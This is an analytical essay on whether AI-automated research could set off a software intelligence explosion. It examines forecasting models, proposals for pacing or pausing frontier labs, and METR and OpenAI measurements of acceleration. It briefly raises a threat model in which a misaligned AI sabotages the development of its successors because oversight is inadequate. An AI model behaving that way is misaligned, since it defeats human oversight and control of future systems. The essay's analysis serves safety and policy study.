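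Another approach is to set conditions for AI research instead of limiting its speed. A company might have to show that it can monitor its automated research before expanding it, or let independent evaluators test a system before the company uses it internally. Chan and colleagues also suggest placing outside auditors or supervisors within AI companies, and compare this to the work of the US nuclear regulator. OpenAI wants developers to agree on capability thresholds and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. It hasn't settled where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass it, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

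Conditions like these don't set a fixed delay, so they may slow a fast loop less than the 30-day example suggests. AI could speed up safety work as well as other research, and OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon. If reviews shortened at the same rate as the rest of each round, they would always add the same percentage to its length. But Chan and colleagues regard reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem, and warn that without enough oversight a misaligned system could sabotage the development of its successors. If people insist on understanding each system themselves, reviews can't get much shorter and will take up a growing share of each round as the rest speeds up.

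Several groups have called for companies or countries to slow down together. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). A September document on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) called on the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties could verify.

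Most of these proposals would make it possible to slow the loop later, but none specifies how fast it should run. Chan and colleagues warn that an explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare rules and ways to check compliance beforehand. They mention, as one option, working with data centre operators on ways to pause particular research workloads.

### The cost of pausing alone

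A company that pauses while its competitors continue falls behind, and it falls further behind when progress is fast. During a 30-day pause, a competitor's software improves by 26% if it doubles every 90 days, and fourfold if it doubles every 15 days. The delays that would do most to slow a fast loop would therefore also put a company that accepted them alone furthest behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that increasingly agree a slowdown may be needed, but can't slow down alone without losing too much ground to competitors.

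In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited this decision that November when it organised a statement calling the company unsafe. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both paused training in the summer of 2026, while they were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Competition evidently doesn't rule out a pause of a few weeks. But these pauses followed embarrassing incidents, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

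Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

Governments also face pressure not to fall behind their rivals. President Trump at first delayed the executive order on early access because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). An international agreement would reduce this pressure only if each country could check that the others were complying. Compliance would be harder to check than if countries only had to count new data centres, because a software explosion needs no new chips.

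A government could also abuse the power to slow research. Chan and colleagues worry that it could hold back every company except one it favoured. The June order makes this concern plausible, although it doesn't prove favouritism. According to CEPA, the White House acted after a warning from Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Anthropic says it received a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details. Slowing research would also postpone medical and other benefits.

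### How forecasters treat a slowdown

Some forecasts explicitly assume no deliberate slowdown. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. To get an overall probability from such a forecast, readers have to estimate the chance of a slowdown themselves. For example, if an event has a 60% chance without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 45%.

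Others discuss a deliberate slowdown separately from their forecasts. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin gives four main reasons why AI that matches people across the board might take longer than expected. They concern the skills AI research requires, abilities current training may not produce, how well training on one kind of task carries over to others, and the shortage of compute for experiments. He doesn't include a deliberate slowdown, although he ends by arguing that AI companies should get more time.

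The chance of a slowdown also depends on how fast AI is progressing. Companies and governments are more likely to intervene if they can see that an explosion has begun, but that is also when competitors have most to gain by continuing. They would have time to notice, negotiate and act if the explosion took two years, but if a 1,000-fold gain took only six months, it might be over before they had agreed on what to measure.

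## How much progress do the models predict before the slowdown?

If nobody intervenes, Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought gives a 57% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and an 18% chance that it would compress at least ten. Other forecasts range from less than one order of magnitude (OOM) of software progress to growth that accelerates without limit. They differ mainly in how they assume r falls as software improves, and in whether they assume AI researchers can make up for a fixed supply of experiments.

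### How the simulation works

The simulation starts when a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 AI copies of the same ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. The number of chips stays fixed. The simulation then advances one doubling of software at a time, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as having twice as many AI researchers.

By this measure, software doubled about every three months when people did the research. Davidson and Houlden start from six months for training efficiency and halve it, because a better training method also makes AI more capable. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so a year of overall progress is worth eight doublings, three years 24 and ten years 80. (These are smaller steps than doublings of effective compute, of which three years of progress takes only ten.)

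Each run draws a value for four inputs.

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress when AI takes over the research | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) at that point | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 to 16 | 11 |
| Returns to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

The last input is the number of times the pace of software progress doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles. If it is 0.3, doubling the number of researchers makes software improve 23% faster. Both this value and r already account for a fixed supply of experiments.

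The estimate of the initial speed-up is based largely on opinion. The five AI researchers whom Forethought interviewed expected, on average, that such a workforce would make overall AI progress 5 times as fast. Software supplies only half of that progress, so it would have to improve 10 times as fast. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the average was 14 times, or 28 for software. The median of 8 is lower than both software figures. It is close to what the model's equation implies, since 900 times as much labour gives a speed-up of 900^0.3, or 7.7.

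After each doubling, the program calculates how long the next one takes:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)).

It then subtracts a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero when software reaches its ceiling. With every input at its median, the first doubling takes 11.4 days and the second takes 11.0. The table continues this median case with a smooth version of the same equations.

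| Point in the median case | r | Progress so far, in years' worth | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is fastest | 1 | 1.8 | 5 months |
| Three years' worth is complete | 0.87 | 3 | 7 months |
| Pace is back to where it started (8 times the human pace) | 0.82 | 3.5 | 9 months |
| Pace is back to that of human researchers | 0.54 | 6 | 2.5 years |

The first year brings a little over four years' worth of progress. (A footnote in the paper converts years to doublings at four per year, which would put the ceiling only half as far away in these units. The first year would then bring about three years' worth, but no run could ever fit ten years into one. Eight per year is the reading that fits the published results.)

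### Why acceleration can end early

If r falls linearly from its starting value, r₀, to zero as software approaches the ceiling, it passes 1 after software has covered a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance. That fraction is one sixth at the median starting value of 1.2 and 72% at a starting value of 3.6. If r starts below 1, progress never accelerates.

The fraction of the distance to the ceiling that software covers before it stops accelerating doesn't depend on how far away the ceiling is. With r at 1.2, acceleration ends after 2.7 years' worth of progress if the ceiling is 16 years' worth away, and after one year's worth if it is 6 years' worth away. In either case five sixths of the distance remains, and software covers the next part nearly as fast as before. In the median case, software makes six years' worth of progress at above-human pace, more than two thirds of it after acceleration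 has ended.

Acceleration also contributes little there, since progress at its fastest is only 31% faster than on the first day. Almost all of the speed comes from the initial jump, and r mostly determines how long that speed lasts. That changes at the top of the range for r, as the next table shows with the other three inputs kept at their medians.

| r at the start | Acceleration ends after | Fastest pace, compared with human researchers | Progress in the first year |
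|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | No acceleration | 8 times | 0.9 years' worth |
| 1.2 | 1.8 years' worth | about 10 times | 4.3 years' worth |
| 3.6 | 7.9 years' worth | about 6,500 times | almost 11 years' worth |

In the last row, software would at one point double every 20 minutes. No company could train a new model in that time. The main version of the simulation includes training time in the initial pace but sets no minimum length for later rounds.

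The straight line is a guess, and Davidson and Houlden say it could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. If r stayed at 1.2 until just before the ceiling and then collapsed, the median case would cover all 11 years' worth of progress in about ten months. If r dropped to 0.6 on the first day and stayed there, the first year would bring only 1.5 years' worth. So r's path can matter as much as its starting value, and nobody has measured that path for software.

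### Three years in one, or ten

The results look like this, with two variants that Davidson and Houlden ran to test them.

| | Main version | With retraining | With a gradual start |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in one year | 57% | 57% | 59% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 19% | 32% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 14% | 24% |

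Most of the runs that fit three years of AI progress into one year fit it into four months or less. Many runs pass the three-year mark easily and many others fall well short of it, so the model's outcomes don't cluster around a moderately fast explosion.

The initial speed-up strongly affects whether a run makes three years of overall progress in one year. Doing so through software alone requires software to improve six times as fast as it used to, on average over the year. The initial speed-up is at least six in 60% of draws, close to the 57% that make three years of progress. A run that starts more slowly can still succeed if r is high, and one that starts faster can fail if r is low.

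Ten years of progress in one year requires a ceiling at least ten years of progress away. The ceiling is that far away in 60% of draws, and fewer than a third of those produce ten years of progress in one. Thirty years of progress in one year would require either a ceiling 30 OOMs away, which is far outside the range, or a new kind of AI that improved greatly with little growth in effective compute.

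The retraining variant accounts for the time it takes to train each new generation. For research to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long, so the company uses one extra doubling of software to shorten it. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that the pace of progress then doubles after six doublings of software instead of five. The results barely change, partly because training runs get longer when progress slows, which softens the slowdown. But the variant still lets training time shrink without limit. In the extreme case where r is 3.6, the shortest doubling time rises from 20 minutes to about an hour, which is no more believable. A fixed minimum length for each training round would mainly reduce the chance of ten years of progress in one year.

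The other variant corrects for a bias in the main version, which does not account for AI that falls short of full automation. Such AI would already have sped up research and found many of the easier improvements. The variant starts earlier, with a 10% boost that grows over five years to the full speed-up. It also starts with a higher r (a median of 1.7 instead of 1.2) and a ceiling three years further away, because less of the progress has happened by then. Davidson and Houlden think these more generous inputs explain why the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%.

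They cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what six years' worth of progress, a million-fold increase in effective compute, might amount to. A company that began with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would end up with 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Each would also be better than the top human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a typical one. No experiment supports these figures, but they illustrate why an explosion that "fizzles out" after six years' worth of progress could still change a great deal.

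Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and would trust one significant figure at most. They list reasons it could be wrong in either direction. The model assumes each doubling of effective compute keeps adding as much capability as before, although a company may have to use a lot of its compute to produce good data. It leaves out new chips, which would add to progress, and new paradigms, which could add much more. The current approach could also stop working soon after full automation.

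The program also draws its inputs independently, even though the initial speed-up and p both depend on how much extra labour helps. A low value of one should usually go with a low value of the other, so drawing them separately probably understates the chance of both very weak and very strong explosions.

### What a ceiling does to the 17-month estimate

Chan and colleagues get their estimate of 17 months by keeping r at about 1.39 throughout (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01). Because the difference between λ and β is 0.39, growth becomes ten times as fast once software has doubled

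log₂(10) / 0.39 ≈ 8.5 times,

which is an improvement of 2.6 OOMs. At that point, five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does today.

This calculation includes no initial jump in speed. The loop starts at the pace of human researchers, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months, and accelerates from there, so the first year brings fewer than four doublings, a 13-fold improvement. The first 12-month period that qualifies as dramatic begins about half a year after the loop starts.

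Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r must eventually drop below 1, but their calculation doesn't include this. Davidson and Houlden's straight line can be added to it. Suppose λ stays at 1.40, r falls steadily from 1.39 to zero, and the ceiling is D doublings away. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 2^(λ(1 − 1/r)), with r taking its current value. Multiplying these factors together until r reaches 1 gives the peak growth rate, as a multiple of the starting rate:

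2^(λ·D·(1 − 1/r − ln(r)/r)),

where r is now the starting value and ln is the natural logarithm. With these numbers, the part in the inner brackets is only 0.043. The table gives the result for the near end, middle and far end of the range for the ceiling.

| Ceiling | Doublings to the ceiling (D) | Acceleration ends after | Peak growth, compared with the start | Software gain in the best 12 months |
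|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs away | 20 | 1.7 OOMs | 2.3 times | about 50-fold |
| 11 OOMs away | 37 | 3.1 OOMs | 4.6 times | about 1,300-fold |
| 16 OOMs away | 53 | 4.5 OOMs | 9 times | about 150,000-fold |

Growth never becomes ten times as fast in any of these cases. That would require a ceiling at least 16.6 OOMs away, although in the original calculation it takes only 2.6 OOMs of progress. With the ceiling in the middle of the range, the fastest 12 months come in the second year and bring just over the 1,000-fold progress that counts as dramatic.

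An initial jump in speed changes the predicted progress far more than a more distant ceiling does. If software progress became eight times as fast on the first day, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, the first year would contain about 22 doublings with the ceiling 11 OOMs away and 13 with it 6 OOMs away, both well past ten. So a nearby ceiling prevents dramatic progress here only if the loop has to speed up gradually.

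A λ below 1.40 with the same r would make acceleration weaker still, and the initial jump even more important.

### Better judgement about experiments

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts less weight on the number of AI researchers and more on their "research taste", which is how well they choose research directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. In the model's first stage, AI takes over all the coding. In the second, its research taste matches that of the best human researcher, which completes the automation of AI research. In the third, AI improves itself until it levels off near the limits of intelligence.

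By then, faster coding helps less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Better research taste still helps because it makes each experiment more valuable. The explosion therefore depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

The model tracks uplift, which is how many times faster research goes because of AI. With the median settings, if research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of uplift would take 20% longer than the last, so a 32-fold rise would take over seven times as long as the first doubling. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. This figure isn't directly comparable with the chance that r starts above 1, because uplift can keep rising while progress slows down.

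The full model also includes better coding and growth in compute. In 26% of simulations with Eli Lifland's settings, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year, and in 43% it does so within three years. Superintelligence here means AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over a typical professional, at virtually all mental work. Lifland raised these chances to 30% and 60% to account for factors the model leaves out, such as AI that helps to make chips. A later version adds the time needed to retrain models, which makes the fastest cases less likely.

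According to AI Futures Project, the limits of intelligence slow the approach to superintelligence somewhat but usually don't change it much. When an explosion fizzles in this model, it is usually because ideas have become too hard to find with the available compute, and adding more chips can restart it.

Both groups compared their results with the median forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Davidson and Houlden's model gives roughly a 20% chance that the explosion would be faster than that forecast, and the AI Futures Model gives a 38% chance that it would be at least as fast. Part of the difference is probably due to growth in compute, which only the AI Futures Model includes.

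Forecasters have since moved the starting date earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on the AI Futures Model, now expects the explosion in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. An earlier start may also mean starting closer to the ceiling, so it doesn't imply a bigger explosion.

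### Less than one order of magnitude

Erdil and Barnett's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, gives the most sceptical forecast. They accept that a software explosion would be about as likely as not if research needed only researchers. But research also needs data from experiments. With the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and experimental data at 0.7, the value they take from manufacturing, they expect an explosion to fizzle out before software has improved tenfold.

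Davidson and Houlden set σ to 1, which is the main assumption that separates the two forecasts. Their median inputs correspond to a λ of 0.6, a β of 0.25 and equal weights on labour and compute. With these values, 900 times as much labour makes software progress 7.7 times as fast if σ is 1, but only 2.5 times as fast if σ is 0.7. At a σ of 0.7, no amount of labour could make progress more than 2.6 times as fast.

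Progress also stops accelerating. Once labour is that plentiful, doubling it again adds almost nothing, so r falls from 1.2 to about 0.1. The first year then brings about six of the simulation's doublings, or nine months' worth of ordinary progress, instead of more than four years' worth. Each of these doublings is about half a doubling of training efficiency, so training efficiency rises roughly eightfold, which fits Erdil and Barnett's "less than an order of magnitude".

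They say that no good estimate of σ exists for AI research. They argue that, of the fields they looked at, AI has had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter but, as they acknowledge, doesn't show how far researchers could replace experiments. They also point out that decades of better programming tools have brought no explosion in research. This is fair evidence that automating one part of the work isn't enough, but it can't show what would happen if AI did all of it.

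Erdil and Barnett conclude that an explosion driven by software alone is unlikely, but they don't rule out a σ of 1 or more. Their limit also depends on a fixed supply of useful experiments, and that supply would grow if better software reduced the resources each experiment needs.

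## Do measurements so far show the loop speeding up?

On several measures, AI progress sped up in 2025 and 2026, and AI's help with research probably explains part of this. The measurements don't yet show a loop that would keep accelerating by itself. AI companies were also adding chips and changing how they train models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence in the most detailed study of any one company.

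### What each possibility predicts

If the loop is getting stronger, each doubling should take less time than the last. A new training method would also shorten the doubling time, but only once, and it would then hold steady. If a bottleneck limits progress, doubling times should stay the same or lengthen even as AI does more of the work.

Growth in the number of chips makes these patterns harder to tell apart. OpenAI's stock of chips grew about fourfold a year through 2025, so a steady doubling time might hide falling returns to research that would show up once the stock stopped growing. Measures of output also lag, because a gain in capabilities becomes visible only after a company has built it into a model (METR, 2026).

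### Task lengths

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR estimates it by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, then fitting a curve of the AI's success rate against the logarithm of those times. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

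The first three rows below come from Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Historical average, as of August 2025 | about 210 days |
| 2024 | about 185 days |
| 2025, up to August | about 135 days |
| METR's November 2026 update | about 110 days |

This looks like a strengthening loop, but the rows aren't fully comparable because METR has changed its tasks. The pace is also only about a fifth faster than Tadepalli's figure for the whole period since 2023, which is one doubling every 131 days. Going from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months works out to one doubling every 4.2 months, not 3.6.

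The trend is fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves are less certain, since a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Estimates for individual models are less certain still, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for one model. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the current rate, so an apparent acceleration based on a few recent models could easily be noise.

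Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models were past this range by March 2025, so correcting for the difference would make earlier progress look slower and the later speed-up larger.

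None of this shows what caused the speed-up. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four capability measures and linked it to reasoning models. Those three measures mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can use reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore explain much of the speed-up without AI systems doing the research.

The speed-up may also cover fewer kinds of work than it appears to. In one task from METR's update that called for judgement, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks there,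 and that at an 80% success rate OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend. If real research resembles this work more than METR's tests, the 3.6-month figure overstates the loop's strength.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first and main stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word fragment that came next. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports losses on a sample of the company's own code that it kept out of training: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%.

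In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, loss should have been getting harder to reduce.

The factor of seven is so large mainly because the baseline was slow, though. As thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. Before that, loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That took about a year at most, so the rate was at least half that of 2026.

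gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem with a model from about March 2026, which its president described as two years of research arriving at once. It could then quickly use the compute it had built up in the meantime. OpenAI largely agrees, attributing the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to automation. It adds that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models.

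The plateau may also be partly a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into fragments after GPT-4, and longer fragments are harder to predict, so later models would look worse than they were if OpenAI didn't correct for the change. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. But Microsoft reports a loss of 0.819 for its own model on the same data, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the low losses probably don't come from something peculiar to OpenAI's training.

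Loss also covers only one stage of training. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that loss doesn't depend on the later stage, reinforcement learning. Two indexes that combine many benchmarks show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's hypothesis for this gap, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

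### Two years of progress in one at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, they judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

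METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted.

The public can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The benchmark scores are public, but people interpret them differently. Ord attributes part of the rise to a one-time jump from the much larger training run behind Anthropic's Mythos model, which leaves progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) fits a similar jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

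*nostalgebraist's Shortform* raises a more damaging objection. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but this happened in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents weren't yet good enough to help much with research. Anthropic's doubling came about a year later. In both cases the slope changed suddenly and then stayed about the same, whereas a loop that was getting stronger should have kept bending the curve upwards. So Anthropic may just have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

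METR gives related reasons it might be overestimating the speed-up, including Anthropic's unusually slow start between 2023 and 2025 and an index that favours checkable tasks. But it also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, which a single change of method wouldn't explain. The details are redacted, so it is hard to tell how strong this evidence is.

The AI Futures Project's November update moved its forecasts sharply earlier but adds little independent evidence. It relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, and thezvi describes the update as a response to METR's report. Any reason to doubt the twofold figure is therefore also a reason to discount the new forecasts.

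### How much of the work AI does

By Anthropic's count, the share of its research work that Claude did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a calculation that extrapolating these figures would put Claude in charge of most research by mid-2027. But the remaining tasks may be harder to hand over, so the trend could flatten.

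The 26% can't account for a doubling by itself. If the work had to happen in sequence and AI did 26% of it instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of the speed-up must therefore come from AI helping people with the rest, as Anthropic's staff also told METR.

Other measures of input have risen much more than progress has. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An earlier analysis by METR (2026) shows that the increase is consistent with very different speedups in coding. AI might have made coding only somewhat faster, if extra code was very valuable, or at least 23 times as fast, if other work held researchers back so much that they had little use for more code.

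Staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is double what they reported a few months earlier. People may be bad at judging their own productivity, but even if the estimate is right, a 12-fold gain in productivity has only about doubled the pace of progress. Some bottleneck already seems to be cancelling most of the benefit of the extra labour, though not enough to prevent a speed-up.

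### How far current systems are from a self-sustaining loop

AI can speed up research without making it accelerate for long. To see the difference, let S be the factor by which AI's help multiplies the pace of software progress, and suppose each doubling of software raises S by a factor of 2^ε. With chips and human staff held constant, the standard equation becomes

dA/dt = c·S·A^(1−β), with S proportional to A^ε.

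The growth rate is then proportional to A^(ε−β), so progress keeps accelerating only if ε is larger than β. With full automation, ε equals λ, and the condition is again that r exceeds 1.

METR's figures allow a very rough estimate of ε. The estimate assumes that software used to supply half of Anthropic's progress and compute the other half. If total progress doubled while compute's contribution stayed the same, software must now be improving three times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase, S is 2.6, or 1.4 doublings, over about a year.

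If software efficiency used to triple every year, progress at three times that speed means 4.8 doublings a year, so ε is about 1.4/4.8, or 0.29. Ho and Whitfill's average β is 1.01, more than three times as high. Davidson and Houlden count software doublings differently, and their median inputs imply a β of 0.25. In their units ε is about 0.11, a bit under half of the 0.25 needed to sustain acceleration. On either set of numbers, acceleration would fade if Anthropic's chips and staff stopped growing while AI remained as limited as it is now.

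However, ε would probably rise as AI took over more tasks. When a few tasks limit the pace of research, automating the last tenth of the work speeds it up far more than automating the first tenth. Current systems can therefore be well short of the threshold and still cross it fairly quickly.

### Why the curve cannot show where the ceiling is

Even very accurate measurements of a loop's early growth would be little help in predicting where it ends. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, r starts at 1.2 and the first doubling takes 11.4 days. The sixth doubling takes about 9.7 days if the ceiling is 16 years' worth of progress away, and about 10.0 days if it is only 6 years' worth away. Telling these cases apart would require measuring doubling times to within about 3%, but METR's interval for Anthropic's speed-up is far wider than that, running from 1.5 to 2.8.

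Pretraining loss has a similar problem. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so loss has a floor above zero, but OpenAI doesn't know where it is. If the floor were 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 since GPT-4 would have removed nearly half of the avoidable loss, and at the 2026 rate the rest would be gone in about a year. If the floor were 0.3, the same fall would have removed only a quarter, and the rest would take about three years. Even if the curve flattened, AI might still be improving, because OpenAI expects small reductions in loss near the floor to bring large gains in intelligence.

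### Which measurements would show an early slowdown

If the loop is slowing down, each unit of effort should start to yield less before progress itself slows. For example, if staff productivity doubled again but models improved no faster, that would suggest a tightening bottleneck. Companies could also report how much loss falls at a fixed amount of training compute, which would separate the effect of better software from that of more chips. The length of each round of improvement would matter too, because under Ord's theorem acceleration can continue forever only if the rounds keep getting shorter.

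The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips, so the hardware and the goal stay constant. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records, according to METR (2026). If each further percentage cut in training time took more attempts than the last, even after AI agents joined in, returns would be falling faster than AI was adding effort. But the contest records only successful attempts, and methods that help a model with 124 million parameters may not help one a thousand times larger.

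Anthropic gave METR much of the data that such a check would need, including the history of its algorithmic efficiency and compute use. METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would hold back further progress within the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times as it got more information, and Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis.
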